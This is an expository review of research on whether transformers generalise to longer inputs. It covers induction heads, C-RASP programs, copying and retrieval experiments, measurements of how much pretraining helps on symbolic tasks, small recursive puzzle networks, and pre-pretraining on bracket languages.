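Suppose a model reads the string `k 7 m 3 p` and then the query `m`, and must answer with the symbol to the right of `m`. Two attention heads in different layers are enough:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it and store that symbol. The position of `3` now holds its own symbol and a note that `m` came before it.
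2. In a later layer, an induction head works at the query. It looks for a position whose note matches `m`, finds `3` and copies it to the output.

To answer with the symbol to the left of `m`, the later head attends to a position that itself holds `m` and copies the note stored there, which is `7`. Veitsman and colleagues call this an anti-induction head. Both circuits need the same number of heads and layers, so the architecture doesn't obviously favour either one.

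Copying repeats the same lookup. After writing `k 7`, the model uses `7` as the query, and the induction head returns `m`. To copy the string backwards, the model starts from `p`, and the anti-induction head returns `3`, then `m`, and so on.

Both circuits have difficulty when a symbol occurs more than once. In `k 7 m 3 p m 9 t`, the positions of `3` and `9` both record that `m` came before them, so matching the query against these records can't distinguish the two. The study therefore varies whether symbols repeat, whether the answer is to the left or right, and whether the first or last occurrence of the query counts.

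### C-RASP, a language for what transformers compute

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024 as a small programming language whose programs a transformer can run. Each position in the string holds yes/no values and whole numbers. A position gets information from other positions only by counting how many positions, up to and including itself, meet a condition. In the version that Veitsman and colleagues use, it can also limit the count to a fixed distance, such as one step back. It can then add, subtract and compare its counts. A transformer can do the counting because an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions outputs the share of them that meet the condition.

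The program for finding the symbol to the right of a query that occurs once has three steps:

1. At each position, check which symbol is one step back.
2. For every possible pair of symbols, count how often that pair has occurred so far.
3. If the query is `m`, answer with the symbol that completes a pair starting with `m`.

In `k 7 m 3 p` the pairs are `k 7`, `7 m`, `m 3` and `3 p`, so the answer is `3`. For the symbol to the left, step 3 uses the pair that ends in `m`, and the answer is `7`.

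If the query occurs several times and the task uses the first occurrence, the program must also check at each position whether the symbol there has appeared before, so that it can ignore repeats. No C-RASP program can find the last occurrence. When the model reads an `m`, it has no information about whether another will follow. At the final query, the program can count that `m` has occurred twice, but it can't search for "the second `m`", because C-RASP compares counts only within a single position.

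Copying a string with repeats has no program either, because a fixed number of counts can't hold enough information about a long string. A count over 1,000 positions takes about 10 bits, so a program with 100 counts could in principle carry 1,000 random bits from the first half of its input to the second. Over 10,000 positions, each count takes about 14 bits, so the same program could carry only about 1,400 of the 10,000 bits it needs to copy.

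| Task | Example | C-RASP program? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval, query occurs once | `k 7 m 3 p`, query `m`: right `3`, left `7` | Yes |
| Retrieval, first occurrence | `k 7 m 3 p m 9 t`, query `m`: right `3`, left `7` | Yes |
| Retrieval, last occurrence | the same string: right `9`, left `p` | No |
| Copying without repeats | `k 7 m`, forwards or backwards | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | `7 7 m 7`, forwards or backwards | No |

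The left and right versions of a task always have the same result. A transformer can do every one of these tasks up to some fixed length, so the table shows whether one solution works for all lengths.

#### What a program guarantees

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised model of training. For each length n, the model considers all transformers with room for n tokens that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. Simple means few layers and heads, low numerical precision, small weights and little attention between distant positions. The paper proves that if the task has a program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n, twice the maximum length in training. This is because only finitely many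 algorithms are that simple. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and training inputs of that length rule it out.

Tasks without a program have no such guarantee, and any exact solution to them has to grow in size or precision as inputs get longer. A model could still handle somewhat longer inputs, so the evidence that models fail on these tasks comes from experiments. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 17 formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a program and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split for models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on up to 500.

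Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do. C-RASP agreed with 13 of the 16 results on length generalisation, and the next best theory agreed with 10. One of the three results that C-RASP got wrong was for a retrieval task with a single lookup, which is hard according to C-RASP. Small transformers learned the task, and in 5 of 27 configurations they generalised to inputs eight times as long as the training inputs. That test used a version of C-RASP without the "one step back" condition, so the result doesn't contradict the program above.

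The theorem has limits as a guide to practice. It assumes a perfect fit to every short input and doesn't model gradient descent. It also doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) began to address this with the first explicit bounds. The theorem covers models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, or that have no position information, but not models with rotary encodings, such as Llama and Qwen, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Its guarantee for copying without repeats is weaker than it seems, because it assumes a fixed alphabet and a string with no repeated symbol can't be longer than the alphabet.

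Veitsman and colleagues checked the predictions on their own tasks with transformers of two to four layers, trained from scratch on up to 50 symbols and tested on up to 150. With learned position vectors, the results matched the table. With rotary encodings, they matched for retrieval, but a model trained directly on copying without repeats did not generalise perfectly, although a retrieval model applied repeatedly did.

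### What pretrained models do when prompted

Veitsman and colleagues then gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion), in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained up to five solved examples, and the strings were 10 to 50 letters and digits long. Every model found the symbol on the right more easily than the one on the left, and copied forwards more easily than backwards, for every prompt and length.

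The theory does not predict this gap, since equally good programs exist for both directions. The wording of the instructions can't explain it either, because the gap remained when the prompt held only examples. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining builds more and stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads, which would make sense for a model trained only to predict the next token.

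The models' accuracy also did not match the table. They copied strings with repeats forwards almost perfectly, though no program exists for that task, and did badly at retrieving from the first occurrence, which does have a program. Neither result contradicts the theory, because the 50-token strings are far shorter than the passages these models saw in pretraining, and a prompted model has to work out the task as well as do it. Retrieval scores varied a lot with the prompt and were best with prompts that defined the task in mathematical notation and explained an example.

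The left-right gap also appeared in a more practical task. The models read a list of software changes, newest first, and had to repeat it either in the same order, as a programmer would to undo the changes, or in reverse. The Llama models repeated the list almost perfectly but were worse at reversing it. The Qwen models rarely succeeded at the task, even with five entries.

#### Errors in copying nonsense text

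Forward copying looked perfect at 50 tokens, so Veitsman and colleagues tested paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They generated 1,500 passages of "Lorem ipsum", a fake Latin filler text, shuffling words within sentences and repeating some words and sentences. As a check, they had the models copy 500 passages of similar length from recent scientific papers, and even the smaller models made no mistakes.

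The models made occasional errors when copying the nonsense text. The last token before a copy diverged from the original was almost always ambiguous, meaning that different tokens followed it at different places in the passage. In one example, the passage ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but "magnam velit" had appeared earlier, so the model wrote "tempora magnam velit neque" and then repeated the last sentence. An induction head that matches only on the current token would make this mistake.

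This is good evidence about the mechanism, though slightly weaker than the study's figures suggest. Nearly all the errors began at ambiguous tokens. The study reports about 32 ambiguous and 40 unambiguous tokens per passage, but these are counts of distinct tokens in a passage of 500. A token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous, so ambiguous tokens probably take up well over half of the running text, and some excess of errors there would arise by chance.

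### Fine-tuning a larger GPT-2

To test directly whether pretraining lifts the limit, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each of the ten tasks. They used 45,000 to 100,000 training strings of up to 100 characters, then tested the model on strings of 101 to 200 characters. They also shifted each training string to a random starting position, so that the model trained its position vectors up to 200. In the retrieval tests, every occurrence of the query was in the first half of the string, so the model had to look further back than in training.

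The model fitted the training data for all ten tasks. On longer strings, it kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks that have a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on the four that don't (last-occurrence retrieval and copying with repeats). The gap between left and right largely disappeared. So the gap came from pretraining and further training could remove it, but the limit on length matched what the theory predicts for models trained from scratch.

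#### Removing the heads

To check whether the models use these circuits, the researchers disabled them by erasing the note about the previous symbol. An induction head compares the query with the notes, so they erased the note from what these heads match against. An anti-induction head copies the note to the output, so they erased it from what those heads copy. They then had the models copy 100 random strings of letters.

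Removing induction heads made forward copying collapse but hardly changed backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. This was true of both pretrained and fine-tuned models, and in the fine-tuned ones accuracy on the affected task fell to zero. Fine-tuning on forward copying had strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying the anti-induction heads.

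A model trained only on text copies strings of random letters using attention heads that match symbols by content. This is some of the best evidence that training on text leaves reusable operations in the weights. But a small transformer can also learn such heads from the copying task itself, so the experiment doesn't show that text is necessary for learning them.

#### What the fine-tuning test leaves open

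The study fine-tuned only one pretrained model and did not train a GPT-2 of the same size from random weights on the same strings. Its models trained from scratch are far smaller, with at most four layers. The results therefore don't show whether pretraining let the large model learn from fewer examples, or lose less accuracy on the four hard tasks, than it would have without pretraining. A task counts as solved only if the model is right on every longer string, so a pretrained model could get twice as many right as one trained from scratch and still fail.

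GPT-2 also fits the theory unusually well because it uses the type of position encoding that the theorem covers. Veitsman and colleagues add that these limits might seldom matter for a model trained on very long documents, since it may rarely receive an input longer than those it was trained on.

### Does more pretraining extend the range?

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They took released copies of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on adding numbers written in reverse and on finding the shortest path through a maze. The longer a copy had pretrained, the better it did on inputs longer than those in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model could not add reversed numbers, and the maze symbols were new to it.

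Pretraining can increase the length at which a transformer starts to fail at addition, but it doesn't prevent the failure. This is compatible with the theory, because although addition of arbitrarily long numbers has no C-RASP program, the theory doesn't predict how far past its training lengths a model will get before it fails.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer ones. They then added training examples of up to 32 digits from two simpler tasks: adding digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. The models could then add numbers well over 16 digits long, though some random seeds did much better than others. Long examples of an unrelated task, copying the first number, did not help. Pretraining data may help in the same way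 as the simpler tasks, by giving the model long examples of related operations. However, SmolLM's data included code as well as prose. The study also compares later copies of the model only with earlier ones, the earliest saved after 160,000 steps of pretraining.

### Copying errors in frontier models

Scale alone has not removed the limit on copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce two-symbol strings of about 130 to 4,000 tokens. The models failed on many strings that fitted easily into their input windows, and on longer ones accuracy often fell well below 50%. In another test, Wen and colleagues held the length at 1,000 tokens, built each string by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens, and changed some tokens at random. All three models made more errors when more blocks were left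 intact, so the difficulty comes from repetition as well as length.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with strings of letters. Frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they often stopped too early or kept going. Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers cannot avoid this. When a computer rounds to three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 is still 1,000, however often it adds the 1. Attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions in a similar way, so after enough identical letters, one more changes nothing and the model can't reliably stop at the right length. Making the network wider doesn't help. The proof covers models with no position encoding and some with a simple penalty for distance. It doesn't cover rotary encodings, but the researchers' own small models with those encodings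 also failed.

Changing the position encoding, by contrast, helps a great deal. Guo and colleagues had a two-layer transformer record each position's distance from a start marker as remainders after division by small primes. Number embeddings store last digits in much the same way, as described in the last section. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, no two distances below 5,005 have the same four remainders, and the trained model copied almost perfectly up to about that length. On random and moderately repetitive strings, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

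Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break, so that a symbol and its copy stand in the same column. One-layer models with this position encoding copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length. They also pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with this encoding and then fine-tuned them on copying. These models copied strings longer than those in fine-tuning and did about as well on common-sense questions as models with the usual encoding. Qwen3-8B, which is several times larger and uses the usual encoding, still failed after fine-tuning on the same copying data. On this task, the two-dimensional encoding helped more than additional size and pretraining.

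Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained models from several companies, using prompts with a description of each task, three solved examples and no written-out reasoning. At the largest size, 128, the models reliably solved only two kinds of task, both of which require spotting a single item in a list. They failed to identify the more common of two symbols in a string or fetch the item at a given place in a list, although four-layer transformers learned both tasks from scratch. The pretrained models weren't trained on these tasks, so the results reveal little about what they could learn, but they show that pretraining had not prepared the models to do these tasks from a prompt.

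### Written-out reasoning steps

All these results come from models that answer directly. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks in the same comparison up to size 128, but not binary addition. In principle, a transformer can compute much more when it writes intermediate steps, since with enough of them it can simulate any computer program.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps won't necessarily learn steps that keep working on longer problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that if the steps use a fixed set of symbols and follow a C-RASP program, the task belongs to TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel counting can solve. That class already contains everything a transformer can do without writing steps. The underlying theorem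 covers models with learned position vectors or no position information, but Kraus and colleagues argue from other recent work that rotary encodings should have the same problem.

The obstacles they identify are copying with repeats and finding the last occurrence. A model that writes out its work has to keep copying earlier results and looking up the latest value of something, so these two tasks turn up again at every step. Kraus and colleagues propose a fix for each:

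- To make copying easier, they give each position its own label, so `a a b` becomes `a 1 a 2 b 3`. No label repeats, so an induction head can find its place.
- To find a latest value, they have the model write changes instead of values. Suppose x starts at 0 and the log reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1". There are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so x must now be 1. The model only has to count, which C-RASP allows.

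With both fixes and an unlimited supply of labels, they proved that a transformer can learn to imitate any computer program and generalise to longer inputs, under a similar idealised model of training. In practice the improvements were smaller. Transformers with 25 million parameters were trained from scratch on problems up to length 30. When they logged changes, they could tell whether strings up to twice that length had an even number of ones, but they couldn't do so with ordinary steps. On a task that tracks a series of reorderings, labels alone extended the range to 1.7 times the training length.

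The labels also helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which received them only in prompt examples. The models' accuracy on logical formulas and reorderings generally rose, with the largest gains on the longest problems. Evidently, pretraining on text had not taught them to use such labels unprompted, but it had given them enough skill with numbered lists to benefit immediately.

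*The Imitation Game* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 18 tasks with steps that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. On most of the difficult tasks, the model kept its accuracy on inputs longer than those in training. It also did better than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters to Qwen's 7 billion, so the format of the steps mattered more than size on these tasks. All the models in the comparison were pretrained on text, so the comparison doesn't measure what that pretraining contributed.

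## How much task data there is, and which baseline

Pretraining can only add what the task's own data doesn't teach. A model trained on fifty sums depends on what its weights already contain, while ten million sums can produce a good adder from random weights, as Zhong and Andreas showed. The gain from pretraining should therefore be large when examples are scarce and shrink as their number grows. It also depends on the baseline, because a better way of training from random weights reduces the gain.

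Earlier results mostly fit this pattern. On differential equations, for example, Noorbakhsh and colleagues' pretrained model did better than the baseline with less data and worse with more. The pattern doesn't hold when there is too little data for either model to learn. With ten training strings, pretrained and untrained BERT both did no better than chance on the string and number tasks.

### Measuring pretraining in task data

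Accuracy is an awkward unit for this gain, since ten extra points may be worth a few hundred examples on one task and a million on another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it in data instead. They asked how much more task data an untrained model of the same size would need to do as well as the pretrained one. Their task was predicting the next token of Python code, and they went about it like this:

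1. Train models from random weights on different amounts of Python, and record how well each predicts code it has not seen.
2. Pretrain a model of the same size on 24 billion characters of English text, then fine-tune it on a small amount of Python.
3. Find how much Python the untrained model needed to predict equally well, and subtract the Python used in fine-tuning. The remainder is the "effective data transferred".

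A pretrained model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as an untrained one with about a thousand times as much. Over a wide range of model and dataset sizes, the results followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the Python used in fine-tuning (both in characters), N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and k is about 19,000. Because the exponent on D_F is so small, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes pretraining worth only 1.5 times as much, and its value relative to the real data drops quickly. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives:

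| Python used in fine-tuning | What pretraining is worth | Multiple of the real data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 characters | about 140 million | 470 |
| 3 million characters | about 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million characters | about 325 million | 11 |

The direct measurement in the first case was about 1,000, so the formula seems accurate to within a factor of roughly two. It holds only while the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what a model of that size can use, so the last row is the least certain.

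Model size matters more than data in this formula. Making a model ten times larger increases the gain from pretraining about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. When Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python fixed, models without pretraining stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept getting better. A comparison that uses a large model and little data, like the three-billion-parameter T5 on 1,000 container puzzles, therefore favours pretraining for both reasons.

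Pretraining hurt performance when data was plentiful. Models with a million parameters did better from random weights when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, and the small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data they could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification". However, they did little tuning and used settings suited to training from scratch on text. They say that better settings might have prevented the harm.

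Python is also not very far from English. Programs contain comments and readable names, and web text contains some code. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether this code explained the head start. They estimated that their larger text models, before any fine-tuning, predicted Python as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They then added that much Python to the text. If the head start had come only from code already in the text, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the head start probably came from the natural language.

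Pretraining helped even more when its data was closer to the task. If other programming languages replace half of the text, the fitted formula gives about 550 million characters for the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, nearly four times the figure for text alone.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) covered one pair of data sources and a task without right answers, so none of these numbers transfers directly to sums or palindromes. It also did not examine how the benefit changes with the amount of pretraining data. But its method works for any task, and few studies of symbolic tasks use it.

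### When the fresh start wins

How soon a model trained from random weights overtakes a pretrained one depends on how well the pretraining matches the task. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) shows such a crossover with GPT-2 networks. The networks were pretrained on related numerical tasks rather than language, so the experiment doesn't test what pretraining on text contributes.

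In each task, the answer is a weighted sum of 60 input numbers plus a little noise. The model isn't given the weights and must predict the answer to a new case from 40 solved ones. One network first trained on many such tasks, in which some inputs usually mattered much more than others. The other started from a random initialization. Both then trained on 64 to 512 examples of a new task in which the importance of the inputs was reversed. The pretrained network had lower error than the other with few examples but higher error with many.

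Gozeten and colleagues also calculated where the crossover falls for a much simpler model, with one attention layer and a single training step. If n is the number of solved cases in the input, d the number of input numbers per case and k the number of training examples, and all inputs matter equally, the pretrained start wins as long as

k/d < (n/d + 1)² ÷ (n/d + 2)

With 400 input numbers and 200 solved cases, the right-hand side is 1.5² ÷ 2.5 = 0.9, so the pretrained start does better up to about 360 training examples. If the pretraining tasks match the new one perfectly, the fresh start never catches up, however many examples there are. If the pretraining tasks never involved the inputs that now matter, the fresh start does better at every training set size.

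The exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because a single step can't move pretrained weights very far and a longer run could undo more of a bad match. The direction of the effect is more believable, since Hernandez and colleagues found the same reversal in small language models.

Training time has a similar effect. Gu, Payani and Ellis (*PRECOCIAL*, 2026) pretrained very small transformers on data from programs that a language model had repeatedly rewritten, and compared them with transformers pretrained on other artificial data. The first group's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.78 to 1.55 lower after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning and 0.06 to 0.14 lower after 20,000. They note that image-recognition models trained from scratch have likewise caught up with pretrained ones when trained for longer.

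### Pretraining on the task's own inputs

A better baseline that uses no outside data can also shrink the gain from language pretraining, as the ListOps result of Amos and colleagues showed. They first trained the model to fill in hidden symbols in the task's own inputs, which they call self-pretraining. This also helped on the other tasks in the Long Range Arena, a collection of classification tasks on very long sequences. ListOps is the only one of these tasks that tests a formal rule written in symbols.

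| Accuracy | Pythia 70M, random weights | Pythia 70M, pretrained on text | Another transformer, random weights | The same transformer, self-pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListOps | 41.2% | 43.1% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Film reviews, letter by letter | 69.3% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 91.0% |
| Matching documents | 76.5% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 52.6% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 86.0% |
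| Tracing lines in a picture | 74.3% | 80.1% | 76.6% | 94.2% |

Pretraining on text helped Pythia least on the symbolic task, by 1.9 points. It helped about as much with photographs (14.9 points) as with film reviews (14.1), which is hard to explain by anything the model learned about English. Across the five tasks it raised Pythia's average from 62.8% to 71.6%. (The paper gives 68.0% for the second figure, apparently because it counts a sixth task as a coin flip for that copy only.)

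The gain from self-pretraining does not come from extra training time. Amos and colleagues trained the from-scratch models until they stopped improving, and on two tasks they also fixed the total number of passes through the data. Using a fifth of those passes for self-pretraining raised accuracy from 79.1% to 90.2% on film reviews and from 75.0% to 84.5% on photographs. Pretraining usually helps most when data is scarce, and self-pretraining did too, even though it adds no data. With S4, a long-sequence network without attention, the gain was modest on the full training sets and reached about 30% on small fractions of them.

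It is unclear what the model learns from self-pretraining on ListOps. The digits in the lists are random, so it can rarely work out a hidden one from its neighbours. It may learn how brackets and operations nest, or self-pretraining may mainly give the weights a better scale. Amos and colleagues did not test random weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones, which would help distinguish these explanations.

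A model pretrained on text may beat one with random weights only because the text supplied something that the task's inputs could also have supplied. Showing that language itself helps therefore requires a comparison with a model pretrained on those inputs. In the palindrome task, for example, a hidden letter always equals the one at the mirrored position, so learning to fill in hidden letters would train the comparison that the task needs. Madasu and Srivastava did not try this, and it might have closed much of the gap between their two copies of BERT.

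The table can't show whether text pretraining would add anything to self-pretraining, because the two gains were measured on different networks. Self-pretraining Pythia once from random weights and once from its text-pretrained weights would have answered this.

### Small puzzle networks against language models

In 2025, two small networks trained from random weights beat much larger language models on puzzles, and many people took this as evidence that pretraining is unnecessary for such tasks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, HRM, with 27 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with about 7 million.

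Both studies use three kinds of puzzle. The Sudokus are so hard that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. The mazes are 30 by 30 cells, with a shortest path of more than 110 steps. In ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees two or three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original, ARC-AGI-1.

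Both networks improve an answer in a loop. TRM stores the puzzle, its current answer and working notes in the form of vectors. It updates the notes six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times. Each training round ends by comparing the answer with the solution and adjusting the weights. The next round starts from the answer just reached, for up to 16 rounds. This loop lets a two-layer network do a computation that would otherwise take hundreds of layers.

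| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high, prompted | not public | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok-4-thinking, prompted | 1.7 trillion | not reported | not reported | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Plain transformer, from scratch | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM, from scratch | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
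| TRM with attention, from scratch | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention, from scratch | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The language models in this table are old. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% when an outside program had it check and revise its answers. But papers on looped networks still use the early models as baselines. For example, *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) compares with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7.

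#### What "1,000 examples" means

HRM and TRM both trained on about 1,000 puzzles of each kind, but for Sudoku and ARC, variants of those puzzles gave them far more examples. Renaming the digits of a Sudoku, or swapping certain rows and columns, gives another valid Sudoku. With 1,000 such variants per puzzle, the standard training set has a million examples (*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, 2026). For ARC, recolouring, rotating, flipping and shifting the grids gives 1,000 variants of each of 960 or 1,280 puzzles. HRM trained on no maze variants, and TRM trained on eight per maze.

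The network can learn from these variants which changes leave a puzzle's logic intact, so the researchers supplied by hand the kind of bias that pretraining is supposed to provide. The variants are not enough on their own, since the plain transformer in the table had them too and solved no Sudokus. When trained on 3.8 million different puzzles, it solved 16.9%, while HRM solved nearly all of them.

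On ARC, the networks also train on the worked examples of every evaluation puzzle, with only the final answers held back, and learn a separate vector for each puzzle. At test time, they solve up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle and take a vote over the answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a released copy of TRM. Without the voting, accuracy fell from 40% to 29.25%. With the wrong puzzle vector, it fell to zero. The first pass through the model's loop already reached 38.25%, so later passes added little.

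ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested HRM on puzzles that were not public. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40.3% and 5.0% on the public puzzles. The language models' scores come from the official leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles, so when both are scored on hidden puzzles, HRM is slightly behind o3-mini-high instead of well ahead. ARC Prize also found that the correction after each round roughly doubled HRM's accuracy, from 19% to 39%, while the inner loop added about three percentage points over a single pass.

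A network can score highly without having learned the rules. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. They conclude that HRM seems to be guessing, and that letting it make more guesses improves its score.

#### Language models that train on the puzzles

Comparing small networks with prompted language models is a poor test of how much pretraining helps, because only the small networks had trained on the puzzles. The entries to the 2025 ARC Prize competition come closer to a fair test. The winner, NVARC, took a pretrained model, trained it on large numbers of artificial puzzles and trained it again on the worked examples of each test puzzle. It scored 24.0% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents a puzzle. A language model that fills in the whole grid at once came second with 16.5%, and another system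 that trains at test time came third with 12.6%. TRM scored 7.8% on public puzzles, well below all three.

NVARC's advantage over TRM may not come from pretraining, because NVARC also had artificial puzzles that TRM lacked, and Chollet and colleagues give no result for NVARC started from random weights. They also describe CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, about the same share as the plain transformer that had trained on all the puzzles and their variants.

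Roye-Azar and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B, which scored only 2.15% on ARC-AGI-1. But they trained it briefly, without variants of the puzzles or any training at test time, and they call it a naive baseline. TRM scored 0.38% when they trained it without variants and for only 0.3% of its usual schedule.

No two systems in these comparisons differ only in their starting weights. They also differ in architecture, size, training puzzles, puzzle variants, voting, whether they train on the test puzzles, and sometimes the test set. A clean test would be to train TRM's loop twice on the same million Sudokus, once from random weights and once from the layers of a text-pretrained model of the same shape. Another would be to repeat NVARC's training from random weights. None of these studies ran either test.

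The puzzle results are mainly useful for showing how much a baseline can vary. Models trained from scratch on the same 1,000 Sudokus scored from 0% to 87.4%, depending on the network and the training loop. Replacing attention with a layer that mixes information across a fixed set of positions raised TRM's Sudoku score by 13 points but lowered its maze score from 85.3% to zero.

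## The reverse experiment: symbolic data before language

If language and symbolic tasks share reusable operations, transfer should also work in reverse, so a model that first trains on brackets or sorted lists should learn English faster. Researchers call this first phase pre-pretraining because it comes before ordinary pretraining on text.

The reverse experiment is in one respect a cleaner test than starting from a language model, because random brackets contain none of the facts, sums, code and number words in web text that might help on a later task. Most of the studies also discard the token embeddings and the output layer between the two phases, since brackets and English words have no tokens in common. Only the layers in between carry over, so any benefit must come from a computation stored there or from weights that are easier to train.

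Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found in 2020 that LSTMs trained on music, code or strings of brackets later predicted human language better (recounted in Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026, *What Survives the Reset*). Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee then tried artificial languages in which they controlled how tokens depend on each other. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky moved to transformers and tested the transfer on English, Japanese and Basque. Data in which the links between tokens cross instead of nesting helped most.

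### Which formal languages help

Hu, Petty and colleagues proposed in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) that a useful formal language needs two properties. It should have a hierarchy, as sentences do when one clause sits inside another, and a C-RASP program, so that a transformer can learn a rule that works at any length. A language with 64 types of brackets that may cross has such a program, because the model only has to count each type separately. If the brackets must nest, the model has to track the order in which they opened, which a fixed number of counts can't record.

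The researchers trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models on each language for 500 to 4,000 steps (pre-pretraining), then on web text for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. They measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Other studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss lower by 0.04 means a perplexity about 4% lower. The table shows the best result for each language. The exchange rate is the number of steps on English that one step of pre-pretraining replaces.

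| Pre-pretraining data | Example | C-RASP program? | Loss on English | Exchange rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 3.780 | |
| One bracket type | `((()))` | Yes | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| 64 types, nested | `([{}])` | No | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| 64 types, crossing allowed | `([{])}` | Yes | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| A string and its copy | `123123` | No | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random whole numbers | | | 3.798 | −6.0 |
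| More English | | | 3.754 | 6.7 |

All three bracket languages helped, while random tokens made results worse. Random tokens had improved robot control in the re-test by Wang and colleagues, so the benefit to language models seems to require more than an easier start to training. Hu and colleagues also generated imitation brackets with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as the real ones, but which broke the rule for matching brackets. These helped less than the real ones, though closer imitations helped more.

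The theory fits the results only partly. A single bracket type has both properties but did worse than nested brackets of 64 types, which have no C-RASP program. Nested and crossing brackets performed equally well in the end, and the only visible advantage of having a program is that crossing brackets needed 500 steps of pre-pretraining instead of 1,000. Fittschen and colleagues note that researchers have since found a formal language without a C-RASP program that transfers better than crossing brackets.

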